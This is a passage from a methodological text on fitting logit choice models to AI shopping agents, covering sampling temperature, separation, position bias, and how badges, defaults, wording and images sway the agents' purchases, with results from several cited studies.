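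Suppose a simplified agent first writes one word, "price" with probability 60% or "badge" with probability 40%, and then names lamp A or lamp B. After "price" it chooses A 90% of the time, and after "badge" only 5%, so overall it chooses A 56% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that share to 68%, because it changes the probabilities at both steps. If the agent made a single softmax choice between the lamps, halving the temperature would double the log-odds and raise the share to only 62%, so no fixed pair of scores for the two lamps gives both 56% and 68%.

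An analyst can still fit a logit to such an agent's purchases, as economists do with people, whose minds they can't inspect. The scale is then an empirical summary of the agent's choices. It depends partly on how varied the agent's reasoning is, and can no longer be determined from the temperature setting.

Reasoning can also change the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the small models to explain their reasoning before answering, κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 for Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. A one-token test thus measures a model's immediate preference, which may differ from the preference it acts on when it reasons at length before a purchase.

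### Randomness at temperature zero

Many experimenters set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The same page then produces the same purchase every time, apart from small irregularities in the computation. The random term therefore represents only what the utility equation leaves out, which is how McFadden interpreted it.

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of hotel-booking agents, fits a choice model to answers given at temperature 0 on 450 pairs of hotels. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole pairs. This is appropriate because asking a deterministic agent the same question a hundred times gives only one observation. An analyst who counted all hundred answers as separate observations would report standard errors ten times too small.

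At temperature 0 the scale also depends on the products in the experiment. If one laboratory tests an agent on lamps that differ in many unrecorded ways, and another tests it on lamps that are nearly identical to each other, the first will find smaller weights. Even when every agent sees the same pairs, a ranking by weight on log price mixes price sensitivity with how well the equation describes each agent.

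Raising the temperature doesn't always make choices vary. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a language model judged people's ability from sentences containing words such as "only" and "even". Its answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. Softmax predicts this when one answer scores far higher than the others. If one of two answers scores 10 higher, its probability is more than 99.9% at temperature 1 and still 99.3% at temperature 2.

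### Agents that are too predictable

The ACES products that an agent never bought had no finite fixed effect, and the same problem arises with a cue that an agent always follows. Suppose an agent sees two lamps that are identical except for a badge on one, and it buys the lamp with the badge in all 100 independent trials. A badge weight of 2 gives a log-likelihood of −12.7, a weight of 5 gives −0.67, and a weight of 10 gives −0.005. The log-likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows, so it has no peak. Statisticians call this separation. Software typically stops at some large weight and reports a very large standard error.

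Separation is a practical risk with capable models. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the lamp that was 10% cheaper every time when the listings were otherwise identical, so a logit fitted to those trials alone would have no finite price weight. Ge and colleagues limited their parameters to between 0.01 and 1,000 to avoid such problems. GPT-5.1's determinism parameter for gains reached the upper limit, so its value doesn't measure how much more consistent GPT-5.1 is than a model at 800. *PriceBench* screens out poorly identified estimates, which leaves 20 models in its ranking of how much agents would pay for better reviews, compared with 23 in its ranking of price sensitivity.

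One remedy is penalised estimation, in which the analyst maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty that grows as the weights become extreme. In a simple version, ridge estimation, the penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared weights, but the analyst has to choose the constant. The statistician David Firth proposed a penalty in 1993 that has no such constant. In the badge example, it has the same effect as adding half a purchase to each lamp's total, which gives a weight of ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3. For an agent that bought the first of two identical lamps 65 times out of 100, it would lower the estimate only from 0.62 to 0.61.

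The penalised estimate is finite, but it depends heavily on the number of trials. It would be 3.7 if the agent had followed the badge in all of 20 trials, and 7.6 if it had done so in all of 1,000. Two equally predictable agents could therefore receive very different weights because one was tested in more trials. A lower bound is more informative. If the agent follows the badge in all of 100 purchases, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the weight is at least 3.5.

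A better experiment can improve the estimated weights more than a penalty can. In Buchanan and Foster's calculations, a trial's information about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. A trial where p is 50% gives about 25 times as much information as one where p is 99%. They recommend a broad first round of questions, then a second round near the point where the agent is indifferent.

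For an agent that always follows the badge, this means raising the price of the badged lamp until the agent switches. Suppose it always accepts a 60% premium and always refuses 70%. The weights on price and the badge still have no finite estimates, but the ratio between them must lie between ln 1.6 and ln 1.7, or about 0.47 and 0.53. The experiment can determine what the badge is worth to the agent even when it can't determine the scale.

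### When the weights themselves vary

The models so far give an agent one fixed set of weights. A mixed logit lets the weights vary according to a distribution f(β), and averages the ordinary logit probability over it:

P(j) = ∫ P(j | β)·f(β) dβ

Economists use mixed logits because people differ in their tastes. The analyst estimates the mean and spread of each weight, usually by simulation because the integral has no closed form. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* argues that variation between repeated runs is noise around a single judgement, whereas variation between people reflects real differences. If the model, prompt and products are all fixed, the random term already accounts for the variation between runs, so a thousand runs of one agent, unlike a thousand shoppers, have no population of tastes to estimate.

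A mixed logit makes sense when groups of trials differ in something that could change the weights. The badge may matter more for washing machines than for toothpaste, or more under one prompt than another. The ABxLab experiments showed that personas, which are descriptions of the user in the instructions, can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 3 on a badge under half the personas and a weight of 0 under the other half. When two lamps are otherwise equally attractive, the agent buys the badged one 95% of the time under the first half and 50% under the second, for an average of 73%. A single logit fitted to all the trials would give a weight of about 1, which describes neither group.

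Telling such a split from noise takes several trials with each persona. If each persona chooses only once between two tied lamps, a population split evenly between weights of 3 and 0 produces the same 73% choice share as a population in which every persona has a weight of 1.

The choice of language model is another source of variation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) compared nine open-weight models on air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that results depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt. This is a reason to fit each model separately. Nine models are also too few to estimate a distribution across models well, and an average over nine models is of little use to someone who has already chosen one agent.

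Some of the variation between personas may also be in scale. A detailed description of the user could make an agent more consistent about everything, which would raise all its weights together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) allows for variation in both taste and scale, after other researchers had argued that much of the apparent difference in consumers' tastes was a difference in scale. Separating taste from scale still depends on assumptions about the shape of each distribution. Analysts often have to rely on such assumptions when they study people, who tire after a few dozen questions, but an experimenter can run an agent with the same persona on thousands of pages, estimate that persona's weights separately, and see directly whether they all rise together.

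## Order bias as a parameter

When a shopping agent chooses between lamps on a page, the order in which they are listed can affect its choice. Counterbalancing the order cancels out this effect across trials, while including a position term in the utility equation estimates its size. The same trials can serve both purposes if the experimenter records the order in each one.

### Cancelling order and measuring it

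Counterbalancing hides a fixed habit of taking the first lamp, and it also understates how strongly an agent prefers one lamp to another. Suppose lamp A's utility is 1 higher than lamp B's, and being first adds 2 to a lamp's utility. The agent buys A 95% of the time when A is first and 27% when it is second, which averages to 61%. With no position effect, it would buy A 73% of the time. Because the average is closer to 50%, a logit without a position term would estimate A's advantage at 0.45 instead of 1.

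*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found this compression in data from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and saw every pair in both orders. Across the 27 runs that recorded position, the share of choices that went to the first description ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, order decided the choice for 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders.

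The 83% estimate is also biased, because order tends to decide the pairs that are nearly tied, and dropping those pairs leaves mostly strong preferences. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling the compression.

In the lamp example, the log-odds of buying A are 3 when it is first and −1 when it is second. Their average, 1, is A's advantage apart from position, and half their difference, 2, is the position effect. Including a position term in the model keeps this effect out of the other weights and also measures how much someone who controls the order can sway the choice. Counterbalancing alone is enough for narrower questions, such as each lamp's market share in a shop that shuffles its pages.

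### Forms of the position term

The simplest order-bias parameter is a constant that applies only to the first option. This is enough for a choice between two options, but in longer lists it assumes that the agent favours all the other positions equally. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, found that several older models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the third, a preference that a first-position constant would miss.

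Giving each slot its own term solves the problem but requires more parameters, seven for a list of eight and 159 for a list of 160. For long lists, an analyst can instead let utility fall with the logarithm of position, but this assumes a smooth decline. On a grid, row and column terms, as in ACES, require fewer parameters but cannot represent a preference specific to one corner.

All of these versions add the same amount to an option's utility whatever the options are. An interaction term lets the position effect depend on the utility gap between the options. It is needed only if the effect, measured in log-odds, changes with that gap. A constant bonus already changes more choices between similar options, just as a cue of constant weight changes more choices between matched products, so that pattern alone doesn't justify an interaction. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM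 Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models judging two answers show this pattern, with the most position bias when the answers are close in quality.

### A bonus or a default

Two agents can each take the first of two equally good lamps 65% of the time in different ways. One adds a bonus of 0.62 to the utility of whichever option is first. The other defaults to the first lamp 30% of the time, without comparing the two, and otherwise chooses by an ordinary logit with no position effect. Its rate at a tie is 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%.

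The table shows how often each agent takes the first lamp when that lamp is worse.

| First lamp's disadvantage | Bonus of 0.62 | 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 41% | 49% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 3% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 30% |

No number of trials with equally good pairs can tell these agents apart. The experiment needs pairs in which one lamp is clearly better, shown in both orders. At a disadvantage of 4, a hundred trials should produce about three purchases of the worse lamp from one agent and 31 from the other. The analyst can then estimate both mechanisms together:

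P(first) = d + (1 − d) · exp(v + b) / [1 + exp(v + b)]

Here v is the first lamp's advantage on everything except position, b is the bonus, and d is the probability of the default. Pairs with a large gap between the lamps identify d, because the bonus hardly affects those choices.

Using a longer list can also separate the mechanisms, even if all the lamps are identical. With eight lamps, a bonus of 0.62 gives the first lamp 21% of purchases, while the 30% default gives it 39%. This test assumes neither the bonus nor the default changes with the length of the list.

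The difference can be expensive for the user. At the weight of −0.05 per dollar in the earlier lamp example, a disadvantage of 4 is an $80 overcharge for an otherwise identical lamp. When the overpriced lamp is first, the agent with the bonus buys it 3% of the time and the agent with the default buys it 31% of the time. A seller still has to offer a competitive lamp to the agent with the bonus, but the default guarantees 30% of sales to whoever is first, at any price. Shuffling the page removes that guarantee but does not fully protect the user, because the agent with the default would still overpay in about 16% of purchases.

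Published selection rates are often consistent with more than one mechanism. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first about 94% of the time. If the products were nearly tied, either a bonus of 2.8 or a default of 89% would explain this equally well. In the ACES test where one listing was clearly better, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose that listing, which was 10% cheaper. This is evidence against any sizeable default for that model.

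Economists have modelled a similar default in people as limited attention. In these models, a buyer picks the best option from a consideration set, which contains only the options they look at. A buyer who considers only the first lamp 30% of the time, and both lamps otherwise, behaves exactly like the agent with the default. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) studied hotel searches on Expedia, some of which showed the hotels in random order. Rank affected which hotels people clicked on, but not which of the clicked hotels they booked. Position therefore influenced bookings through what people looked at, and modelling it as a bonus added to every hotel's utility would be wrong. An agent that receives the whole page in its prompt doesn't have to click to see a listing, but it may still fail to compare all the listings.

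*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a model with both kinds of mechanism to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Each language model has a utility term for every answer slot and a separate fallback pattern over the slots, which gets more weight on questions that are harder for that model. Removing the slot terms lowered prediction accuracy on held-out answers from 70.70% to 70.56%, and removing the fallback lowered it to 70.54%. These differences are small, so the two parts may account for much of the same order bias.

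Their fallback mixes log-odds instead of probabilities, so it is also not quite a default. Suppose the fallback had a constant weight of 30% and the agent still chose the first lamp 65% of the time at a tie. If the first lamp had a disadvantage of 4, the agent would then choose it about 10% of the time, which is more often than with the bonus and much less often than with the default.

### Identical and nearly equal portfolios

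Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of position in two ways in their June 2026 portfolio experiment. One measure is a constant, α, which is the average log-odds advantage of the first portfolio, labelled A. They estimated it from pairs in which one portfolio offered more return but also more risk.

The other measure uses pairs in which both portfolios are the same. Reflexivity is the axiom that an option is exactly as good as itself, so a model that satisfies it should choose A and B equally often. The reflexivity index is

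R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)] = 2 / [1 + exp(|g|)]

where g is the log-odds of A against B. If the model never answers anything else, R is twice the probability of the less favoured position. Choosing 65% to 35% gives an index of 0.70, and always choosing the same position gives 0.

Most models scored close to zero. GPT-4o had an index of 0.009 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.072, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 0.000. The table gives the results for the seven models with public weights. The last column converts the index back into log-odds and is a lower bound on the average size of the gap between two identical portfolios.

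| Model | α, main sample of pairs | α, random samples (mean) | Reflexivity index | Gap between identical portfolios, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.836 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.797 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.269 | 1.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.088 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −0.99 | 0.014 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 1.60 | 0.001 | 7.7 |
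| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.72 | 0.000 | 10 |

If position added a constant amount to an option's utility, α would predict the reflexivity index. For Qwen 3 14B, an α of 1.38 implies an index of 0.40, but the measured index was 0.001. In five of the seven models, position had a much larger effect on identical portfolios than α suggests. This may be partly because α is a signed average, so opposite biases cancel, but the models also seem to choose by position when the options don't otherwise differ. Testing an agent only on identical products could therefore greatly exaggerate the position effect in ordinary choices.

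The pattern is also the opposite of what a fixed default would produce. With the 30% default, the position effect in log-odds grows from 0.62 at a tie to about 1.8 when the lamps differ by 4.

Buchanan and Foster then counted how often position decided the choice, meaning that a model preferred the same slot in both orders. They used 180 pairs of each type per model:

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of the 1,260 choices.
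- When higher return came with higher risk, it decided 14%, ranging from 4% for Gemma 4 31B to 20% for Qwen 3 8B.
- When the fitted utilities of the two portfolios were equal, it decided 42%, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In 14% of pairs, the order determined which portfolio the model preferred, even though the two differed in ways an investor would care about. This contradicts the paper's claim that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same.

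The zero for clearly better portfolios is only limited evidence against a fixed default, because the team read the models' scores directly instead of sampling answers and counted a model as preferring whichever portfolio scored higher. A model with a 31% chance of choosing a much worse portfolio when it was listed first would still be counted as preferring the better one. The position effect is largest when the portfolios are identical, which is stronger evidence against a fixed default.

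### Reasoning before the choice

When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the position effect α rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it fell from 0.30 to −1.14. The scale κ also rose, but α still grew in magnitude relative to κ in all four models, and roughly tripled for Llama 3.1 8B.

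Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models a knowledge test, placing the correct answer to each question in each of four positions, and compared accuracy. Without reasoning, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Asking the models to think step by step cut these differences to 5.1 and 1.5 points, while the difference for GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6.

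The two findings are compatible. When a question has a correct answer, reasoning can help a model find it, and position matters little once the model strongly favors one option. Choosing between risk and return has no correct answer without knowing the investor, so reasoning may not produce a strong favorite. A range of accuracies also reflects both position bias and knowledge, since a model that knows more answers will look less biased even if its position term hasn't changed. The portfolio task is probably the closer comparison for a shopping agent with a vague request, although the four models tested on it are far smaller than the leading ones.

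### Longer lists

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions with between 5 and 160 candidate answers, only one of them correct. The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, but the models picked more often from the front as the list grew. With 160 candidate diagnoses for a medical case, Llama 3.1 8B made 81% of its picks from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69%, and Qwen3-30B 46%. An unbiased model would make about 20% of its picks there.

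The preference for early candidates depends mainly on their position in the list, not their number. It remained when the team reversed the numbering so that the earliest candidates had the highest numbers. It also doesn't seem to come from ignoring the end of the list. Phi-4-mini's attention weights, which control how much each part of the text feeds into the computation, were higher for later candidates, even though the model tended to pick earlier ones.

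Lin and colleagues argue that early preferences become harder to overturn as the list grows. When they inserted the correct answer late in a list, it was less likely to overtake the wrong answer that had led in its absence. But the correct answer's lead in score over the best wrong answer also shrank in longer lists. With a smaller lead, even a constant position effect would change more choices, so the shift towards earlier answers does not by itself show that the position term grew. To test that, an analyst would have to estimate the term separately at each list length.

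Shuffling can also protect the user during a single decision. When the team ran each question in several orders and combined the answers, accuracy with 160 candidates rose by about 20 percentage points, but this took extra computation. They tested GPT-5.4 only for accuracy, which fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160, so the results don't show whether its picks also moved towards the front.

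### People and a list of 48 songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents follow each other's recommendations. Its control condition, in which agents could not see each other's choices, also tests whether position affects what they pick. In this condition, 1,440 agents with different personas for each of 13 models saw the titles of 48 new songs in random order and chose four whose lyrics they would read.

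Most models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, spread their picks almost evenly over the 48 positions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early positions. People in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment that also used a randomly ordered list of 48 songs, favoured early positions much more. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the cognitive resources to explore the whole list.

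The comparison is only qualitative, as they acknowledge. The people listened to different songs, decided for themselves how many to try, and used a web page, while the agents had to pick exactly four from a block of text. Still, the explanation fits the small order effect of 4 points among people in ABxLab, who saw only two products and so had little to skip.

The even picks are harder to reconcile with the crowding at the front that Lin and colleagues found. The diagnoses averaged 116 tokens each, whereas a song title is a few words. Lin and colleagues also used small models in their position tests, and one of the two models that favoured early songs was the smallest in the herding study. Option length and model size could both contribute to the difference, but neither experiment varied the two together.

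### Whether one number will do

A single position term is defensible for a given agent, prompt and list length if the position effect stays stable as the gap between the options changes. An analyst can check this by sorting pairs from easy to hard, dividing them into three groups, and comparing the average effect in each. In Buchanan and Foster's random samples, Llama 3.1 70B had an average effect of 0.56, and the three groups differed by at most 0.07. A single term therefore describes its ordinary trade-offs well, though not its choices between identical portfolios. Gemma 2 9B had an average effect of 0.79, but its groups differed by up to 0.90, so the average would be badly wrong for many pairs.

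For Qwen 3 8B, even the sign of α depended on which pairs the researchers chose. It was positive in the main sample and negative in all ten random ones. Order bias can also vary with language and between runs. Li and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points across answer positions in English and by 20.8 points in Chinese. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day.

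Ranking agents by a single order-bias score is therefore hard to justify. It would be more useful to publish how often swapping the positions of two products changes the agent's choice, at several stated differences in quality and for more than one list length. A user could then see whether order affects the choice only when the products are about equally good, or can also lead the agent to choose a much worse product.

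## Measuring the pull of wording and images

An analyst can put a lamp's price or its place in the list into a utility equation as a number, but the sentence "Selling fast, only 3 left!" has no such number. It contains a claim about stock, makes the listing longer and adds an exclamation mark, and an agent might respond to any of these. A photograph has even more features. The analyst has to choose which features to code, and that choice determines what the estimated weight means.

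### An indicator for each cue

The simplest way to measure a sentence's pull is with a variable that equals 1 if a listing contains that exact sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Allouah and colleagues coded the ACES badges this way. If the experimenter adds the sentence to listings at random, the variable's weight is the causal effect of adding it, in log-odds. But the weight doesn't show which property of the sentence the agent responded to.

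A comparison sentence helps. Buecheler and colleagues gave the rival product a neutral sentence of similar length, and an analyst can build the same idea into the equation:

V(j) = … + a·s(j) + b·c(j)

Here s(j) is 1 if listing j has any added sentence, and c(j) is 1 if that sentence is the scarcity claim. The weight a measures the pull of extra text, and b measures the additional pull of the scarcity claim. If no listing has a neutral sentence, s and c are always equal, and the data identify only the sum a + b.

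Indicators also work for whole images. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, showed pictures of a shelf with 12 products to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models chose a product by naming the letter attached to it. The team fitted a conditional logit with separate effects for the product, the letter and the position in the image. To separate these effects, they moved the products around the shelf and changed the order of the letters independently. The product effect covers everything about a pack, from brand to colour.

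Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by up to 8.8, depending on the model (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Qwen3.8-Flash). Even in real shelf photographs where the labelled products had been painted over, leaving nothing to choose between, Qwen3.8-Flash picked the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected if it chose evenly among the letters. An experimenter testing an edited photograph who always labelled it A would therefore mistake the letter's effect for the photograph's.

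### Scores for length, tone and brightness

An analyst can measure a sentence's properties, such as its length or how positive it sounds, instead of recording which sentence a listing has. Each weight is then the change in log-odds per unit of the score. Unlike a model with an indicator for each sentence, a model based on scores can also make predictions for sentences that nobody has tested. However, the scores tend to be correlated with each other and with the content of the text, which makes their effects hard to separate.

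An early example comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Its leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, a two-option logit with a constant for each language model. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added terms for the length of an answer and for its lists, headers and bold text. Each term is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

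| Style terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

When answer length was added to the model, the weight on lists fell by almost three quarters. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from length, since answers with more lists are usually longer. The leaderboard also changed, with GPT-4o mini dropping from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th.

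The weight of 0.249 on length could mislead in the same way. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and notes that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning. Other evaluators use the same kind of correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already modelled an automatic judge's preferences with a length term, then predicted them with the length difference set to zero. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and five grades of sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for formatting and loading time.

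These leaderboards include style terms to remove the influence of style from the models' scores. A study of manipulation aims to measure the style weights, so the experimenter should vary style at random, for example by writing a short and a long description of each lamp with the same facts. A rewrite that changes length may also change tone, so the analyst should score other style properties too.

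Controlling for a property also changes what a cue's weight means. If a best-seller claim works partly by making the listing longer, its weight in a model with a length term excludes the effect of the added length. The remaining effect is useful for understanding the agent, but a seller forecasting sales needs the total effect.

Analysts can score images in a similar way. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, measured brightness, colour, layout and the presence of people, objects or text in 562 pairs of an image and a message. They compared these scores with whether people, and models such as GPT-5, judged that the image supported the message persuasively. The images that people judged persuasive were, on average, about as bright as those they judged unpersuasive. But among images meant to persuade through negative feelings, the persuasive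 ones better matched the darkness that such messages call for. A single weight on brightness would have missed this, so an analyst may need to let the weight depend on the message. Park and Kim did not randomise these properties, and nobody chose between products, so their results don't give weights for a shopping agent.

### Learned representations

A neural network can convert a sentence or photograph into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. An analyst can add these numbers to the utility equation, each with its own weight. The choice model may then capture influences that nobody thought to score.

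The weight on any one number in an embedding usually has no plain meaning. The embedding of a lamp's photograph also describes the lamp, so the weights mix the appeal of the product with the appeal of the picture. The analyst can remove much of this problem by using the difference between the embeddings of an original photograph and an edited one of the same lamp. With a thousand weights to estimate, the analyst also needs many trials or a penalty on large weights. Embeddings are therefore better suited to finding influences that an experimenter can then test one at a time.

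### Preselected products and customer ratings

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used indicators to study agents that operate a web browser. Each agent shopped for a meal in a mock grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as bread and coffee beans. The control group saw no nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer choices without removing options. For a second group, the store had already selected one product in each category. For a third, one product in each category was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

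The team ran 3,600 agents, based on six models with reasoning either switched off or set to high, and recorded 21,600 choices. The store randomised the products' positions, and each product was the nudged one for half of the agents. The logit describes the probability of choosing the target, which is the nudged product or, in the control group, one picked at random:

log-odds(target) = β₀ + β₁·default + β₂·social + β₃·reasoning + β₄·default·reasoning + β₅·social·reasoning + u(agent)

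The last term is a random intercept, which allows each agent's six choices to resemble each other. With added controls for the model's provider and size, preselecting a product multiplied its odds of being chosen by 8.9, and the satisfaction label multiplied them by 38.7. For a product with a 50% chance of being chosen, these effects would raise that chance to about 90% and 97%, respectively.

High reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the preselected product (odds ratio 0.51) but multiplied the odds that it followed the satisfaction label by 1.7. The estimates for individual models are less uniform. The table gives the estimated percentage of choices that went to the nudged product, without and with reasoning.

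| Model | Preselected, no reasoning | Preselected, high reasoning | Satisfaction label, no reasoning | Satisfaction label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 73 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89 | 88 | 91 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 48 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 | 88 | 83 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | almost 100 |

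Reasoning clearly weakened the default's effect in three of the six models, by far the most in Gemini 3.5 Flash. It clearly strengthened the label's effect in only two models, both small, and slightly weakened it in GPT-5.4. Several models followed the label so consistently without reasoning that they had little room to follow it more.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects susceptibility instead of reducing it. But an agent that relies less on preselection and more on customer satisfaction may be reasoning better. The shop gave agents little information besides a picture and a brief description, so high customer satisfaction was good evidence about quality, while preselection was weak evidence at best. An experimenter could distinguish these readings by putting the label on a product that is visibly worse, or by telling the agent that the shop assigns the labels at random.

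The default also differs from a persuasive sentence because the agent can follow it by doing nothing, so some of its weight may come from agents that never compared the two products.

The equation has no terms for the products. Each product's appeal cancels out of the average because each product was the target for half of the agents. But strong preferences between products still tend to shrink the estimated odds ratios, as ignoring differences between pages did in the earlier badge example. The random intercept captures only the part of these preferences common to all six of an agent's choices. A conditional logit with a constant for each product would capture the rest.

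Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the satisfaction label every time, so ordinary maximum likelihood could not produce a finite weight for it. The team used Bayesian estimation, with a prior distribution that makes extreme weights less likely. The resulting weight of 9.3 (95% interval 5.7 to 17.2) depends partly on that prior, and only the lower end of the interval is very informative about the model.

### Four pencils

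*Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, fitted conditional logits that do include attributes. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which ran on GPT-4o and shopped by looking at screenshots. It chose among four pencils with the same picture, random prices between $10 and $20, and random ratings between 3 and 5 stars. In each run, one pencil had a dark pattern, a design element meant to push buyers towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The pattern was either a "Buy Now" button, a scarcity notice, or a badge saying "500+ others bought this today". Each dark pattern had 201 runs.

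In a follow-up, two pencils tied for the best price and rating, and one had the dark pattern. The table compares that pencil's predicted share, based on the logit weight, with its observed share in 20 runs.

| Dark pattern | Weight per star | Weight per dollar | Weight on the pattern | Predicted share at a tie | Observed share at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | −0.58 | – | – | – |
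| "Buy Now" button | 5.03 | −0.41 | 1.06 | 74% | 80% |
| Scarcity notice | 7.74 | −0.70 | −0.11 | 47% | 80% |
| "500+ others" badge | 6.00 | −0.55 | 0.84 | 70% | 80% |

(The thesis misprints the price weight for the runs without a dark pattern. The value here comes from its odds ratio of 0.559.)

The weights on rating and price differ between rows, although the agent and the pencils were the same. But the ratio of the two weights hardly changes. A dollar is worth 0.08 to 0.09 stars in every row, so the four sets of runs seem to differ mainly in scale. The button is worth about 0.21 stars and the badge about 0.14.

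The scarcity notice had no detectable effect in the main experiment, but the agent chose the option with the notice in 16 of 20 ties. Chance could explain some of this difference. The 95% interval for the notice's weight extends to 0.52, and 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of 58%, or a weight of about 0.3. The notice may also matter only at a tie, which a constant weight can't represent.

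In a third experiment, Shulman put the dark pattern on the more expensive of two equally rated pencils. When the prices differed by one cent, the agent bought the more expensive pencil in none of 20 runs without a dark pattern and in 7 of 20 with the "500+ others" badge. The logit weights imply purchase rates of about 50% without the badge and 70% with it. As in ACES, a tiny difference decided the choice when the products were otherwise identical. When the prices differed by 50 cents or more, the badge had no significant effect.

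The "Buy Now" button is a poor test of persuasion because it also changed the task. It let the agent buy the pencil directly from the shop page, and the prompt included the instruction to "proceed efficiently", so an agent that used the button was partly doing what it was told.

### From one sentence to a family of cues

Halimeh and colleagues describe their satisfaction label as social influence, and Shulman describes the "500+ others" badge as social proof. The label multiplied the odds by 38.7 and the badge by 2.3. The two experiments used different models, and the pencils had prices and ratings that could outweigh the badge. The cues also give different information, the label about how satisfied customers are and the badge about how many there are, so neither number measures the effect of social influence in general.

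The same problem affects other categories. In the experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, one scarcity sentence made one model more likely to choose a product and another model less likely, and the effect of an expert endorsement depended on the product. An experimenter who tested only one combination of sentence, product and model could have reported that appeals to scarcity or authority work, or that they don't, depending on the combination.

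A random-effects model treats the tested sentences as a sample from a family. The weight of sentence c is

b(c) = μ + u(c)

where μ is the family's average weight and u(c) is the sentence's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The analyst estimates μ and τ together. One sentence is not enough to estimate τ, however many trials it gets.

Suppose that τ is 0.5 and the budget is large enough to measure one sentence's weight with a standard error of 0.1. That weight estimates the family average with a standard error of 0.51, because the sentence may be far from typical. Spreading the same trials over ten sentences raises the standard error for each sentence to 0.32 but lowers it for the family average to 0.19. ABxLab's ten cues would allow this kind of analysis, although they span several families.

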